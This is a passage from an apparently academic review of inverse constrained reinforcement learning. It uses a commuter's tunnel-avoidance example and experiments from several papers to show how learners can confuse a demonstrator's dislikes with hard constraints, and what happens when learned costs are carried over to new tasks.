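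$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) + H(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \epsilon\big).$$

For any fixed price, the term λε is the same for every policy. Maximising *L* therefore means maximising the reward *r* − λ*c*, plus entropy, with no limit at all. That is the problem of someone who merely dislikes the cost, by λ per unit. If the price is zero she exceeds the limit, and if it is very high she stays well below it. At some price λ* between the two, her best policy π* has a cost of exactly ε. For every policy π that respects the limit,

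$$J_r(\pi)+H(\pi) \;\le\; L(\pi,\lambda^*) \;\le\; L(\pi^*,\lambda^*) \;=\; J_r(\pi^*)+H(\pi^*) .$$

The first step holds because the cost of π is at most ε, the second because π* maximises *L* at that penalty weight, and the third because the cost of π* is exactly ε. So π* is also the best policy for someone who has no dislike but must obey the limit.

A rule that the commuter may use the tunnel on at most one trip in ten leads to the same behaviour as a dislike worth 6 minutes. In both cases, she takes the tunnel on 10 per cent of mornings, the main road on 74 per cent and the ring road on 16 per cent. The ten-minute dislike matches a limit of about three trips in 200. Observing more mornings of the same kind can't distinguish a limit from its matching dislike, because both produce exactly the same frequencies.

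*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves this equivalence for any number of constraints and states when it holds. Some policy must satisfy all the limits while giving every option at least a small chance, which is a version of Slater's condition. The demonstrator's best policy must also be unique, which the entropy term ensures. The limit must also bind, meaning that she would exceed it if she could. Otherwise the equivalent penalty is zero and the constraint does not affect her behaviour.

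A ban fails Slater's condition because no policy can obey it and still give the tunnel a nonzero probability. Only an infinite penalty would keep a noisy commuter out of the tunnel altogether, so 200 trips could provide some evidence against a finite dislike. For a commuter who never errs, any penalty above 1 unit is enough to rule out the tunnel.

Without the entropy term, a limit and a penalty can differ in another way. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, an agent that never errs chooses between actions worth 0 and 1, and may take the better one at most three quarters of the time, so it takes that action exactly three quarters of the time. The matching penalty on that action is 1, which makes both actions worth 0, so every mixture of the two is equally good, including mixtures that break the limit. A perfect optimiser that keeps to a fixed mixture therefore gives some evidence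 of a limit, since a dislike would produce that mixture only by coincidence, but people who choose a little at random give no such evidence.

Researchers who model travel face the same ambiguity. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity choice, notes that two methods may produce the same policy but assign different meanings to the reward and to unobserved constraints. It also notes that when a model leaves out part of the traveller's situation, the learned reward can include the effects of constraints.

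### When the learner already knows the constraints

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main theorem concerns an easier problem than the commuter's, in which the learner knows every constraint, has unlimited data, and must find the reward.

Even without constraints, inverse reinforcement learning can't find the reward exactly, because of a freedom called potential shaping. We can choose any number η(*s*) for each state, add it to the reward for leaving that state, and subtract the discounted η of the next state without changing behaviour. Ignoring discounting, for example, we could add 3 units to the commuter's reward whenever she leaves a certain junction and subtract 3 whenever she enters it. Every route through the junction gains and loses the same amount, so her choices stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that this freedom remains however rich the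 data.

The theorem adds a further freedom for each active constraint, meaning one whose limit the demonstrator exactly reaches. Under the maximum entropy model with the noise level absorbed into the reward, and in problems with more than one state, the demonstrator's policy π_E is optimal for exactly the rewards of the form

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a\mid s) + \big[\eta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\eta(s')\big] + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \lambda_i\, c_i(s,a), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0 .$$

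The first term comes from how often she takes each action, and the second is potential shaping. Under the third, the reward for anything that uses up an active limit can rise by any multiple of the amount it uses without changing what she does, because the limit already stops her from doing more. In models where she never takes some options, the learner can also lower the reward of those options by any amount. For example, the commuter who never errs could dislike the tunnel by any amount above two minutes.

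Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate the theorem with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions, worth 0 and 2. With entropy regularisation and no limit, it would take the better action 88 per cent of the time, but a limit holds it to 75 per cent. A learner that ignores the limit infers from the three-to-one odds that the better action is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than the other. A learner that accounts for the limit can infer only that the advantage is at least that large, because the agent would take the better action 75 per cent of the time whether it was worth 2 or 200.

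If the constraints are also unknown, many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. The agent's 75 per cent could come from an advantage of 1.1 with no limit, an advantage of 2 with a limit of 75 per cent on how often it takes the action, or a task reward that favours the action by 2 together with an unrecorded dislike of 0.9. An ICRL method that takes the 2 as given rules out the first explanation. The other two fit equally well, but the method can represent only the second, so it attributes the 0.9 difference to a constraint.

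According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward is assumed to be known in order to guarantee identifiability. But this assumption narrows the possible explanations of the behaviour by ruling out any dislikes that the reward omits, even if the demonstrator has them.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that restricting the learner to a narrow enough class of rewards can restore a unique answer. The class must contain no nonzero reward that can be built from potential shaping and the constraint costs. If the commuter's reward can depend only on minutes, the condition holds, because no multiple of the travel times amounts to a penalty for the tunnel alone. If the reward may also include a term for the tunnel, the condition fails. The learner thus gets a unique answer by assuming in advance that the commuter neither likes nor dislikes the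 tunnel itself.

The researchers tested the result on a grid of 36 cells in which the demonstrator earned reward on two cells and had to limit her time in two rectangular areas. The learner was given her exact behaviour, so its errors did not come from scarce data. IRL that ignored the limits, with a separate reward for each cell, imitated her well in the original setting, with a shortfall of 0.010 in reward plus entropy. When the researchers lifted the limits, its shortfall rose to 0.59 because the learned reward still penalised what the limits had restricted. IRL that took the limits into account had a shortfall of only 0.0017 in the new setting, and practically none when its reward could vary only along the edge of the grid. The experiment shows the harm in mistaking a constraint for a preference, which is the opposite of the commuter's error.

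### Whether constraint inference needs a separate constraint

If a price can reproduce the effect of a limit, a learner might do without the limit. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary IRL is enough. They start from a general form of ICRL that searches for a cost function *c*, a price λ and a policy:

$$\sup_{c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c) .$$

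Here *J*(π, *f*) is the expected total of *f* under policy π, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The policy search finds the strongest competitor to the demonstrator, while the other two searches adjust the cost function *c* and its multiplier λ to make the demonstrator look as good as possible by comparison. Because *c* and λ appear only as a product, the learner can absorb λ into *c* and drop one of the three searches, provided it may choose any positive multiple of each allowed cost function. Hugessen and colleagues prove that this leaves the optimal value unchanged whenever the cost functions form a convex cone, which contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members. They also prove, under further assumptions about the policies and the form of the rewards, that the problem is an instance of IRL.

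Networks like Anwar and colleagues' don't meet the cone condition because their outputs must lie between 0 and 1. Doubling such a network's cost may push it above 1, so the Lagrange multiplier is still needed to scale the cost.

Hugessen and colleagues compared their simplified method, plain IRL, with a standard implementation of ICRL on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay on one side of a line. They measured how often a run broke the constraint and how much reward it earned before the first violation. Plain IRL broke the constraint less often, and the difference was statistically significant on three of four summary statistics. It generally earned more reward too, though not always significantly more. A version with three further modifications earned significantly more on all four statistics. The results varied widely between runs, and the two methods used different reinforcement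 learning algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues do not claim that IRL is better in every case.

The modification that helped most penalised any cost the network assigned to states the demonstrator had visited, but let costs grow freely elsewhere. Anwar and colleagues' penalty instead discouraged constraints everywhere. The new penalty suits settings like these experiments, where every attractive place the demonstrator avoided really was off limits. It would not discourage a false constraint on the tunnel, because the commuter never went there.

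The theorem means that when ICRL learns a dislike as a constraint, the learned function could equally be a correction to the reward. Nothing in the original task shows which it is, and the choice affects behaviour only when the learner uses the function in a different task.

Yue and colleagues compared the two uses directly, with two learners that could each query a simulator for the outcome of any action and for what the demonstrator would do in any state. One learner looked for a correction Δ*r* that, added to the known reward, made the demonstrator's policy optimal, so that no action she avoids is worth more than the ones she takes. The other looked for a cost function, which has to give extra cost to each avoided action that the known reward rates above the ones she takes. Like Zhang and colleagues, Yue and colleagues reason that such actions "must violate the underlying constraints",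 which again assumes that the known reward is everything she cares about.

The cost learner has to estimate the value of each avoided action to identify which ones earn more, so its upper bound on the number of samples is larger. The bound also increases as the smallest differences in value shrink. A larger upper bound doesn't prove that a method needs more data, but the corrections did converge faster in all four of Yue and colleagues' grid worlds.

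The advantage disappeared when they moved the results to new environments. In their worked example, a demonstrator goes around a forbidden cell to reach a goal worth 10. With a correction of −3 on that cell, the detour is worth 2.40 and going straight through is worth 1.90, so the agent reproduces her detour. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and some moves have random outcomes. Going through is now worth 6.80 and the detour 4.05, so an agent with the same correction enters the forbidden cell.

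The result was the same in the four grid worlds, where Yue and colleagues raised the goal's value from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled the frequency of random moves. The learned costs kept the agent out of the forbidden cells and let it earn as much reward as the demonstrator, but the corrections led to violations. In a soft-constraint test that changed only the reward, the correction remained safe until the goal's value reached 1.6 times the original, while the learned cost was safe at every value they tried, up to 2. A simulated running robot also broke its constraint under a transferred correction after they increased its rewards by 10 per cent and added noise to its observations.

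Learned costs can also fail when the constraint is soft and the environment changes. Suppose that entering a cell truly costs 1 and the limit is 0.8, ignoring discounting. An inferred cost of 0.85 is enough to keep the agent out. If attempts to enter later succeed only 90 per cent of the time, the inferred expected cost falls to 0.765, which is within the limit, but the true expected cost is 0.9, so the agent breaks the constraint. A change in rewards can't have this effect, because the limit applies to cost alone.

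### What transfer does to a false constraint

In each of these experiments, the demonstrator was under a real constraint, so resistance to higher rewards counted as a success. If the demonstrator in the worked example had merely disliked the cell, by 3 units, a learned ban would have made her take the detour in the new environment and lose 2.75.

Yue and colleagues' safety guarantee for hard constraints covers the actions that earn more reward than the demonstrator's choice in both environments. When the constraint is false, the same guarantee means that the agent will avoid a permitted action in new tasks, however much more reward it would earn.

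Hugessen and colleagues maintain that IRL loses nothing in transfer. They propose reusing the learned function as a constraint and finding a new penalty weight for it in each task. Yue and colleagues' corrections failed because they kept the old weight. The two groups therefore disagree less about what to learn than about how to reuse it. Keeping the weight fixed treats the demonstrator's avoidance as a dislike, while raising it as far as needed to enforce the constraint treats her avoidance as a prohibition.

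Assuming a ban and assuming a dislike are both risky for the commuter. Suppose she has the ten-minute dislike and, for simplicity, never errs. One learner infers a ban, and another infers the smallest penalty that explains her ordinary mornings, which is just over two minutes. Both then choose her route on days when accidents slow the other roads.

| Minutes the tunnel saves | Her own choice | Learner with a small penalty | Learner with a ban |
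|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Another road | Another road | Another road |
| 5 | Another road | Tunnel, 5 minutes worse for her | Another road |
| 30 | Tunnel | Tunnel | Another road, 20 minutes worse for her |

In the original task, shown in the first row, both learners look perfect. In the second row, the small penalty fails because her ordinary mornings show only the minimum strength of her dislike, and the learner used that minimum as its estimate. Her loss from this mistake is always less than 8 minutes, because she prefers the tunnel herself once it saves more than 10. The false ban does her no harm until the tunnel saves more than 10 minutes, but after that her loss grows by a minute for every extra minute saved, without limit. If the city really had closed the tunnel, however, the learner with the small penalty would send her there as soon as it saved three minutes.

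## Soft constraints learned with the reward still assumed known

A learner that infers a ban keeps the commuter out of the tunnel no matter how much time it would save her. One possible remedy is to let the learner infer a soft constraint, which is weaker than a ban. Researchers have developed several kinds of soft constraint, while still assuming that the task reward is known.

### A budget, a probability or a penalty

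A budget is the cost limit of a constrained MDP, with the threshold ε set above zero.

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 3-unit energy limit. As a hard constraint, the limit applies to every run, but as a budget it applies only to the average, so some runs may use more.

A permission probability replaces the all-or-nothing factor in the maximum entropy model with a number φ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a course of action is permitted:

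$$P(\xi) \propto e^{R(\xi)}\,\phi(\xi), \qquad \phi(\xi)=\prod_t \phi(s_t,a_t) .$$

A penalty subtracts an amount *w* from the reward:

$$P(\xi) \propto e^{R(\xi)-w(\xi)} .$$

Only the penalty directly represents a dislike. If the commuter dislikes the tunnel as much as ten extra minutes of driving, *w* is 5 units for any trip through it.

A permission probability φ can predict the same trips, because multiplying by φ has the same effect as adding ln φ to the reward. The ten-minute dislike corresponds to a φ of *e*^(−5), or about 0.7 per cent. If φ is a probability, the tunnel is almost certainly off limits, whereas if it represents a penalty, the tunnel is open and she will drive through it to save more than ten minutes. Both interpretations fit the record equally well, so they differ in how the learner uses φ afterwards.

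A budget can have the same effect as a dislike only while conditions stay the same, because limits and penalties are equivalent for one task at a time, and new conditions change the task. Suppose the commuter never errs, and accidents make the tunnel 30 minutes quicker than any other road on one morning in ten. With a ten-minute dislike, she uses it on exactly those mornings. A budget of one tunnel trip in ten predicts the same behaviour, since she would use her limited trips when they save the most time. If roadworks then make the tunnel 30 minutes quicker every day, she will use it every day, but the budget still allows only one trip in ten and would leave her 20 minutes worse off on each of the other days, after allowing for her dislike. If the accidents stop instead, an agent with the budget will use its allowance on ordinary mornings to save two minutes, which leaves her 8 minutes worse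 off each time.

### Learning a budget

Gaurav and colleagues' method takes a set of demonstrations, the task reward and a fixed budget, and returns a cost function and a policy. It keeps a growing collection of policies and alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward within the budget under the current cost function, and add it to the collection.
2. Change the cost function to make the cheapest policy in the collection as expensive as possible, while keeping the demonstrator's own average cost within the budget.

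A commuter takes the main road every day. The budget is 0.1, and costs range from 0 to 1 and all start at zero. The first policy takes the tunnel every day, so the learner raises the tunnel's cost to 1. The next policy takes the tunnel one day in ten and the main road otherwise. The learner then raises the main road's cost to 0.1, the most that the demonstrator's budget allows. Driving on the main road every day now uses the whole budget, so the third policy takes the main road every day, as the commuter does, and the process ends. The constraint is soft in form, but on ordinary mornings it keeps the agent out of the tunnel entirely. A dislike of more than two minutes would have produced the same demonstrations and therefore the same constraint.

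Gaurav and colleagues prove that the alternation ends with a policy equivalent to the demonstrator's, assuming non-negative rewards, a finite number of policies and no other policy that earns exactly what hers does. The proof works for almost any behaviour because the reward itself can always serve as the cost function, scaled so that the demonstrator's total exactly meets the budget. Every policy that earns more than she does then breaks the constraint. In the commuter's case, this would be a rule against getting to work faster than the main road allows. The theorem shows that some constraint can account for her choices, but not that she is under one. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, with an imperfect demonstrator, the method would similarly learn alternative constraints that make the flawed behaviour optimal.

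They take the reward as given for simplicity, because it is hard to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. They also fix the budget in advance, since doubling both the cost function and the budget leaves the constraint unchanged. That holds only if the cost function can take any value, but their network's outputs lie between 0 and 1. In their grid worlds, raising the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 led the network to assign high costs to more places. The designer's choice of budget therefore affects which places look costly, as well as how often an agent may visit them.

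The experiments measured how far the learned cost function was from the true one, a more direct test than counting violations. The new method had a lower error than Anwar and colleagues' method in all four small synthetic environments, including a pole-balancing task (0.02 against 0.21). It also learned the more accurate constraint on a simulated running robot (0.05 against 0.35), but there Anwar and colleagues' method matched the demonstrator's behaviour more closely on average, with wide variation between runs. Good imitation is therefore weak evidence of a correct constraint. Here too, the simulated demonstrators had no dislikes missing from the reward.

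### Risk limits and stated confidence

Probability enters constraint inference in another way when actions have uncertain outcomes. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, use a chance constraint, which limits the risk of landing in a forbidden state *x* at the next step:

$$P(s_{t+1}=x \mid s_t,a_t) \le \psi(x) .$$

A ψ of 0 allows no risk of entering the state, and a ψ of 1 removes the constraint. The learner chooses constraints greedily, as Scobee and Sastry's does. For each candidate state, it sets ψ to the lowest value that permits every risk the demonstrator took and leaves every neighbouring state at least one permitted action.

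McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where one move in ten slipped in a random direction. By the fifth round, the method had found the true constraints in the area the demonstrations covered. The sixth constraint it added was false and lay on the edge of that area.

The number ψ describes how much risk a demonstrator tolerates, not the probability that a state is permitted, and it doesn't depend on what she stands to gain. Suppose ending up in the tunnel by mistake is eight minutes worse for the commuter than taking the main road. She should accept a one-in-four chance of that mistake to save anything over two minutes, and a three-in-four chance to save anything over six. If the record contains only small savings, the learner will infer a low ψ and forbid risks that she would accept for a larger saving.

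Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a permission probability and add a measure of confidence in it. They illustrate φ as the fraction of people who would judge a lane change safe. Since the learner has limited data, it is uncertain about this fraction and represents its uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. The user supplies a confidence level λ, and the method uses the largest value φ* for which

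$$P\big(\phi(\xi)\ge \phi^*(\xi)\big)\ge \lambda .$$

A higher λ lowers φ* and so makes the constraint stricter. More data can loosen it again. For a Beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1, which corresponds to eight observations in favour of safety and none against, φ* at 90 per cent confidence is 0.77. With 89 observations in favour and none against, it is 0.97.

A neural network sets the two parameters by comparing a trajectory with each demonstration. The aim is to learn a constraint that, with probability λ, is at least as strict as the true one. If the resulting policy earns too little reward, the user can collect more demonstrations. In one simulated walking task with 150 demonstrations, raising λ in steps from 30 to 90 per cent reduced both violations and reward. With λ at 70 per cent, the violation rate was below 30 per cent on four of five simulated tasks. The exception was a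 pendulum task on which all the methods did badly.

The stated confidence covers uncertainty from having too few demonstrations, but not uncertainty about the reward, which Subramanian and colleagues assume is available. If *r* is the assumed reward, the calculation gives the probability of a constraint given the demonstrations and *r*. The overall probability is

$$P(C\mid \mathcal D)=P(C\mid \mathcal D,r)\,P(r\mid \mathcal D)+P(C\mid \mathcal D,\text{not } r)\,P(\text{not } r\mid \mathcal D) .$$

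Suppose a learner would be 90 per cent confident that tunnels are banned if it knew the reward was complete, but only 25 per cent confident if it knew the reward omitted a dislike. If the record leaves these two possibilities equally likely, the learner should be about 58 per cent confident in the ban. Reporting 90 per cent would assume that the reward is complete.

The guarantee is also one-sided. A learned ban on the tunnel satisfies it even if nothing bars the commuter from going through, because the ban is still "at least as strict" as the true constraint. Collecting more ordinary trips may not help. Subramanian and colleagues suggest using their method to set a minimum gap between cars. A gap that drivers merely find comfortable could satisfy the guarantee with high confidence even if the safe minimum were much shorter.

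### Learning a penalty

A penalty at least has the right form for a dislike. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) use one in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*. According to Gaurav and colleagues, the method uses maximum entropy IRL to learn a value for each constraint and adds it to the given reward as a penalty. Subramanian and colleagues say that the method returns a distribution over constraints and handles only discrete states and actions.

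In the maximum entropy model, the best-fitting penalty makes the expected number of tunnel trips equal the number in the record. If the commuter used the tunnel on 3 of 200 mornings, the fitted penalty is about 5 units, or ten minutes. With the correct reward for time and enough tunnel trips in the record, the learner can recover how strongly she dislikes the tunnel and predict when she will use it anyway.

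If the record contains no tunnel trips, however, no finite penalty fits best. A prior that favours small penalties keeps the estimate finite, but makes it depend on the number of trips. With an exponential prior whose mean is 1 unit, or two minutes, the most probable dislike is 7.5 minutes after 20 trips without the tunnel, 12.2 minutes after 200 and 16.8 minutes after 2,000. If the commuter never errs, the estimate grows only because more trips were recorded.

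A penalty can also be large enough to act as a ban. *Generative Adversarial Constraint Learning*, one of the methods compared in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adds ln ζ to the reward, where ζ is near 1 for behaviour that looks like the demonstrator's and near 0 for behaviour that doesn't. The penalty grows without limit as ζ approaches 0. In the benchmark's two driving tasks, this method broke the constraint least often, in 14 and 19 per cent of runs, but earned average rewards of −19.3 and −17.0. A method that learned a distribution over constraints broke them in 24 and 31 per cent of runs and earned −0.9 and 4.6.

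Papadopoulos and Vouros use a penalty without trying to recover a constraint. Their method, SafeQIL, is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward, or Q-value, of taking each action in each state. A separate network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrations. Actions earn the task reward in familiar states, but the logarithm of that probability largely replaces it in unfamiliar ones. A state with a probability of 1 per cent scores −4.6 and one with 0.1 per cent scores −6.9. Because the penalty depends on how unfamiliar a state looks, a state that the demonstrators mildly dislike can receive the same penalty as one that is strictly banned.

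SafeQIL also sets a soft cap on Q-values in unfamiliar states, based on an estimate taken from a matched demonstration. If a commuter has never used the tunnel, this cap can remove the advantage that would have made her accept it, however much time it saves. The method can then treat her dislike almost as a ban. But both the penalty and the cap apply to states. If she dislikes an action that leads from one familiar state to another, such as a U-turn on a road she often uses, neither applies directly, and the agent may ignore her dislike.

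Papadopoulos and Vouros trained SafeQIL on 40 human demonstrations, recorded by keyboard, for each of four simulated tasks. In a navigation task, the people averaged a reward of 11.4 and a safety cost of zero. SafeQIL averaged a reward of 5.3 and a cost of 34.2, and an agent trained without constraints averaged 27.5 and 49.2. SafeQIL had a lower cost than the unconstrained agent on all four tasks, but on three of them it earned less reward than the people and incurred a safety cost that they avoided. An agent can therefore be too cautious in some places and not cautious enough in others. In the navigation task, the people may have earned less than the unconstrained agent because of their keyboard skill as well as their care around hazards, and the totals do not separate the two.

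### Speed and distance on the motorway

Researchers have inferred soft constraints from people's everyday behaviour mainly in driving. Gaurav and colleagues used about 100 trajectories from HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They assumed the task was to reach the end of a stretch of road without a collision. They gave the learner a budget of 0.1 and let the cost depend on a car's speed and its distance from the car in front, measured from centre to centre.

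| Speed | Gap inferred by Gaurav and colleagues' method | Gap inferred by the two comparison methods |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | about 60–80 m | about 60–80 m |
| 40 m/s (144 km/h) | about 125–150 m | about 160–180 m |

For their own method, these distances amount to about three to four seconds of driving. The comparison methods required roughly 30 metres more at the higher speed and assigned high costs to more of the situations that the drivers had been in. That counts against the longer gaps, because the recorded behaviour should be acceptable under the learned constraint. But it doesn't show that the shorter gaps are a rule, and Gaurav and colleagues had no true constraint to compare them with.

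Drivers might stay three seconds behind the car ahead because they believe they must, because they feel tense any closer, or because traffic was light and they had no reason to close the gap. The assumed reward gives no value to comfort, so the method can learn a soft constraint against short gaps in all three cases. The recordings show the cars' positions and movements but not the drivers' reasons, so they can't identify a driver who merely likes the distance and might give it up when late for a flight.

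A second experiment shows how easily a learned constraint can encode drivers' goals. Gaurav and colleagues inferred a constraint on sideways speed from about 1,000 recorded lane changes with no other vehicles nearby. The learned function assigns a high cost to moving away from the target lane. They interpret the high-cost region as relatively unsafe or prohibited, and consider the result reasonable. Yet with no other cars around, a driver who wants to change lanes has no reason to steer the other way, whether or not a rule forbids it.

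*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also uses HighD but sets its own limits, a maximum speed of 40 m/s in one task and a minimum distance of 20 metres in the other. The surrounding traffic comes from the recordings, but the demonstrators are artificial agents trained to earn the task reward within those limits. The researchers kept only runs that stayed within the limit, so the demonstrations satisfy the assumption that the demonstrator obeys it. They explain that they could not use the human drivers as demonstrators because nobody knows exactly which constraints those drivers follow.

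This choice lets the benchmark score a learned constraint against a known one, which Gaurav and colleagues could not do with real drivers. It also removes the ambiguity between a dislike and a prohibition, since the artificial agents keep their distance only because of the limit. At 40 m/s, 20 metres is half a second, far less than the three to four seconds inferred from human drivers. Success on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a learner would interpret human gaps correctly. The paper also suggests that constraints such as keeping further back from trucks could make automated driving resemble "human preferences", so it does not clearly separate constraints from preferences either.

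Replacing a ban on short gaps with a penalty would let an automated car follow more closely when the gain was large enough. That would suit people who like the distance, provided that the data contained enough lapses to show how much they like it. For people who keep the distance as a rule, it would be the opposite error, treating a prohibition as a dislike. Softening the constraint is therefore not enough to correct the mistake of treating a dislike as a prohibition. A budget or a risk limit still restricts behaviour however large the gain, and a penalty allows for a dislike only by letting a large enough gain outweigh every real prohibition as well.

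## Learning the reward and the constraints together

Softening a constraint leaves the assumed task reward unchanged. Instead of assuming a reward, some researchers have let the learner infer it from the same demonstrations as the constraints. If the learned reward can include a dislike of tunnels, the learner no longer has to attribute every shortcut the demonstrator didn't take to a ban.

When the reward and the constraint are both unknown, many combinations of the two fit the same record equally well, as the identifiability results showed. A method that learns both therefore needs a rule for what to attribute to the reward and what to the constraint. The designer has to supply this rule, usually as a list of features that the reward may depend on, because it cannot be learned from more trips of the same kind. The rule determines whether a dislike ends up in the learned reward or in the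 constraint.

### Subtracting the task from an overall reward

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) proposes transferable constraint learning (TCL), a method for robots that should carry a constraint over to new tasks. In the main example, a robot learns to move an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees, and then has to do the same with objects of other shapes. The learner receives demonstrations and a set of possible task rewards, but not the task reward itself. The designer defines this set by choosing features by hand, which for the tray task are the positions of the tray and the goal.

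TCL assumes that the demonstrator maximises an overall reward *r*, the sum of a task reward *r*ₚ and a residual reward *r*꜀. The task reward must come from the designer's set, while the residual can be any function that the learner's model can represent. The learner looks for the pair that maximises

$$\Big(\min_\pi J_{\text{IRL}}(r_p+r_c,\pi)\Big) - J_{\text{RD}}(r_p,\pi) .$$

The term in brackets is ordinary maximum entropy IRL, applied to the overall reward:

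$$J_{\text{IRL}}(r,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-H(\pi) .$$

It takes the average reward in the demonstrations and subtracts the average reward and the entropy of the strongest competing policy π. Maximising it yields an overall reward that reproduces the demonstrated behaviour, but its value is the same however *r* divides into *r*ₚ and *r*꜀. The division comes from the other term:

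$$J_{\text{RD}}(r_p,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big] .$$

Here π_p is the policy of someone who cares only about the task reward, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence compares its choices with those of π in the states that π visits. Minimising the divergence pushes the task reward to account for as much of the behaviour as its features allow. The rest of the overall reward is the residual, and its negative becomes the cost in the learned constraint. Training a separate task policy for every candidate reward would be slow, so Jang and colleagues use an approximation in which they estimate each action's value under the two rewards for an agent that follows π, and compare those values.

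To reuse the constraint, the designer writes a new task reward, and the learner limits the cost to the highest value that any step of the demonstrations reached:

$$\xi=\max_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D} -r_c(s,a), \qquad \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,(r_c+\xi)\big] .$$

This threshold ξ permits everything the demonstrator did. The multiplier λ rises until the agent stays within the threshold. Jang and colleagues call the residual a soft constraint, and it acts as a penalty while the learner fits it to the demonstrations. But in a new task it acts as a prohibition, because λ can grow large enough to outweigh any reward.

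### The tunnel with and without a feature of its own

Suppose the commuter has her ten-minute dislike of the tunnel, and TCL has correctly estimated her overall reward as −10 for the tunnel, −6 for the main road and −7.5 for the ring road. Assuming a correct estimate favors the method, because 20 trips without the tunnel can't determine the tunnel's value.

If the designer lists only minutes as a feature, the task reward can include any non-negative penalty per minute. The true penalty is 0.5, but the rule doesn't recover it. The divergence is large when the task policy often does something that the overall policy rarely does, such as taking the tunnel. Any positive penalty per minute makes the task policy take the tunnel more often, because it is the quickest road. At a penalty of 0.5, the divergence is 2.29. At a penalty of 0, the task policy picks each road equally often and the divergence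 is 0.95, its minimum. The rule therefore returns a task reward of zero, and even her wish for a short drive becomes part of the residual.

| Route | Overall reward | Residual, minutes only (best-fitting charge, 0) | Residual, minutes only (true charge, 0.5) | Residual, minutes and tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | −10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Main road | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring road | −7.5 | −7.5 | 0 | 0 |

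Holding the charge at its true value doesn't help, because the residual then equals her dislike. With minutes as the only feature, the tunnel always has a higher cost than any road in her record (10 against 7.5, or 5 against 0). If the threshold applies at every step, as Jang and colleagues intend, the agent will never use the tunnel, however much time it would save.

A single recorded trip through the tunnel would make the threshold rule treat the commuter's dislike as complete indifference instead of a ban. The threshold would rise to the tunnel's cost, no road would exceed it, and λ would fall to zero. The agent would then ignore the residual and drive through the tunnel to save 2 minutes, leaving the commuter 8 minutes worse off.

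If the designer adds the tunnel as a task feature, TCL no longer infers a constraint. A task reward that subtracts 0.5 per minute and 5 for using the tunnel reproduces her behaviour exactly, so the residual is zero everywhere. But her dislike is now part of the task reward, which the designer replaces when the task changes. Unless the designer copies the 5-unit penalty into the new reward, the agent will again use the tunnel to save two minutes.

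If a real rule held her to the equivalent limit of about three tunnel trips in 200, TCL would use the tunnel feature to put that limit into the task reward too, and would transfer no constraint.

### How much task reward leaks into the constraint

Jang and colleagues tested TCL on three simulated tasks: carrying the tray, following a curved wall while staying within a narrow range of distances from it, and wiping a curved surface while pressing with at least a minimum force. For each task, they wrote a constraint, trained a demonstrator under it by reinforcement learning, and recorded 32 demonstrations.

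Jang and colleagues generated 6,000 test environments for the tray, with three types of object. Half had start and goal positions like those in the demonstrations, and half had random ones. A run succeeded if the tray and the object both reached the goal with the object upright. TCL succeeded in up to 89.1 per cent of runs. The next best of five baselines, Anwar and colleagues' method, trailed by up to 72 per cent on objects that had not appeared in the demonstrations. When the start and goal positions were familiar, that method performed similarly to Gaurav and colleagues' method and to a learner that keeps each feature within its demonstrated range, but all three succeeded much less often with new objects. Jang and colleagues suspect that the constraints these methods learned still contained parts of the original task.

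To check this, they had each method learn from 100 demonstrations of a simple reaching task. They then sampled the inferred constraint 1,000 times in each of 100 random environments and correlated it with the true task reward. The correlation should be near zero if the constraint contains none of the task reward. TCL's was, while the baselines' correlations were high. TCL's inferred constraint also correlated more strongly with the true constraint than the baselines' did.

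This is good evidence that learned constraints can include things that are not constraints, even when the learner starts with a predefined task reward, as in Anwar and colleagues' method. It also shows that TCL can keep the task out of the constraint when the designer has chosen the right features. The designer had done so in the three main tasks, where the demonstrator's reward depended only on how close it was to the goal and the features described exactly that.

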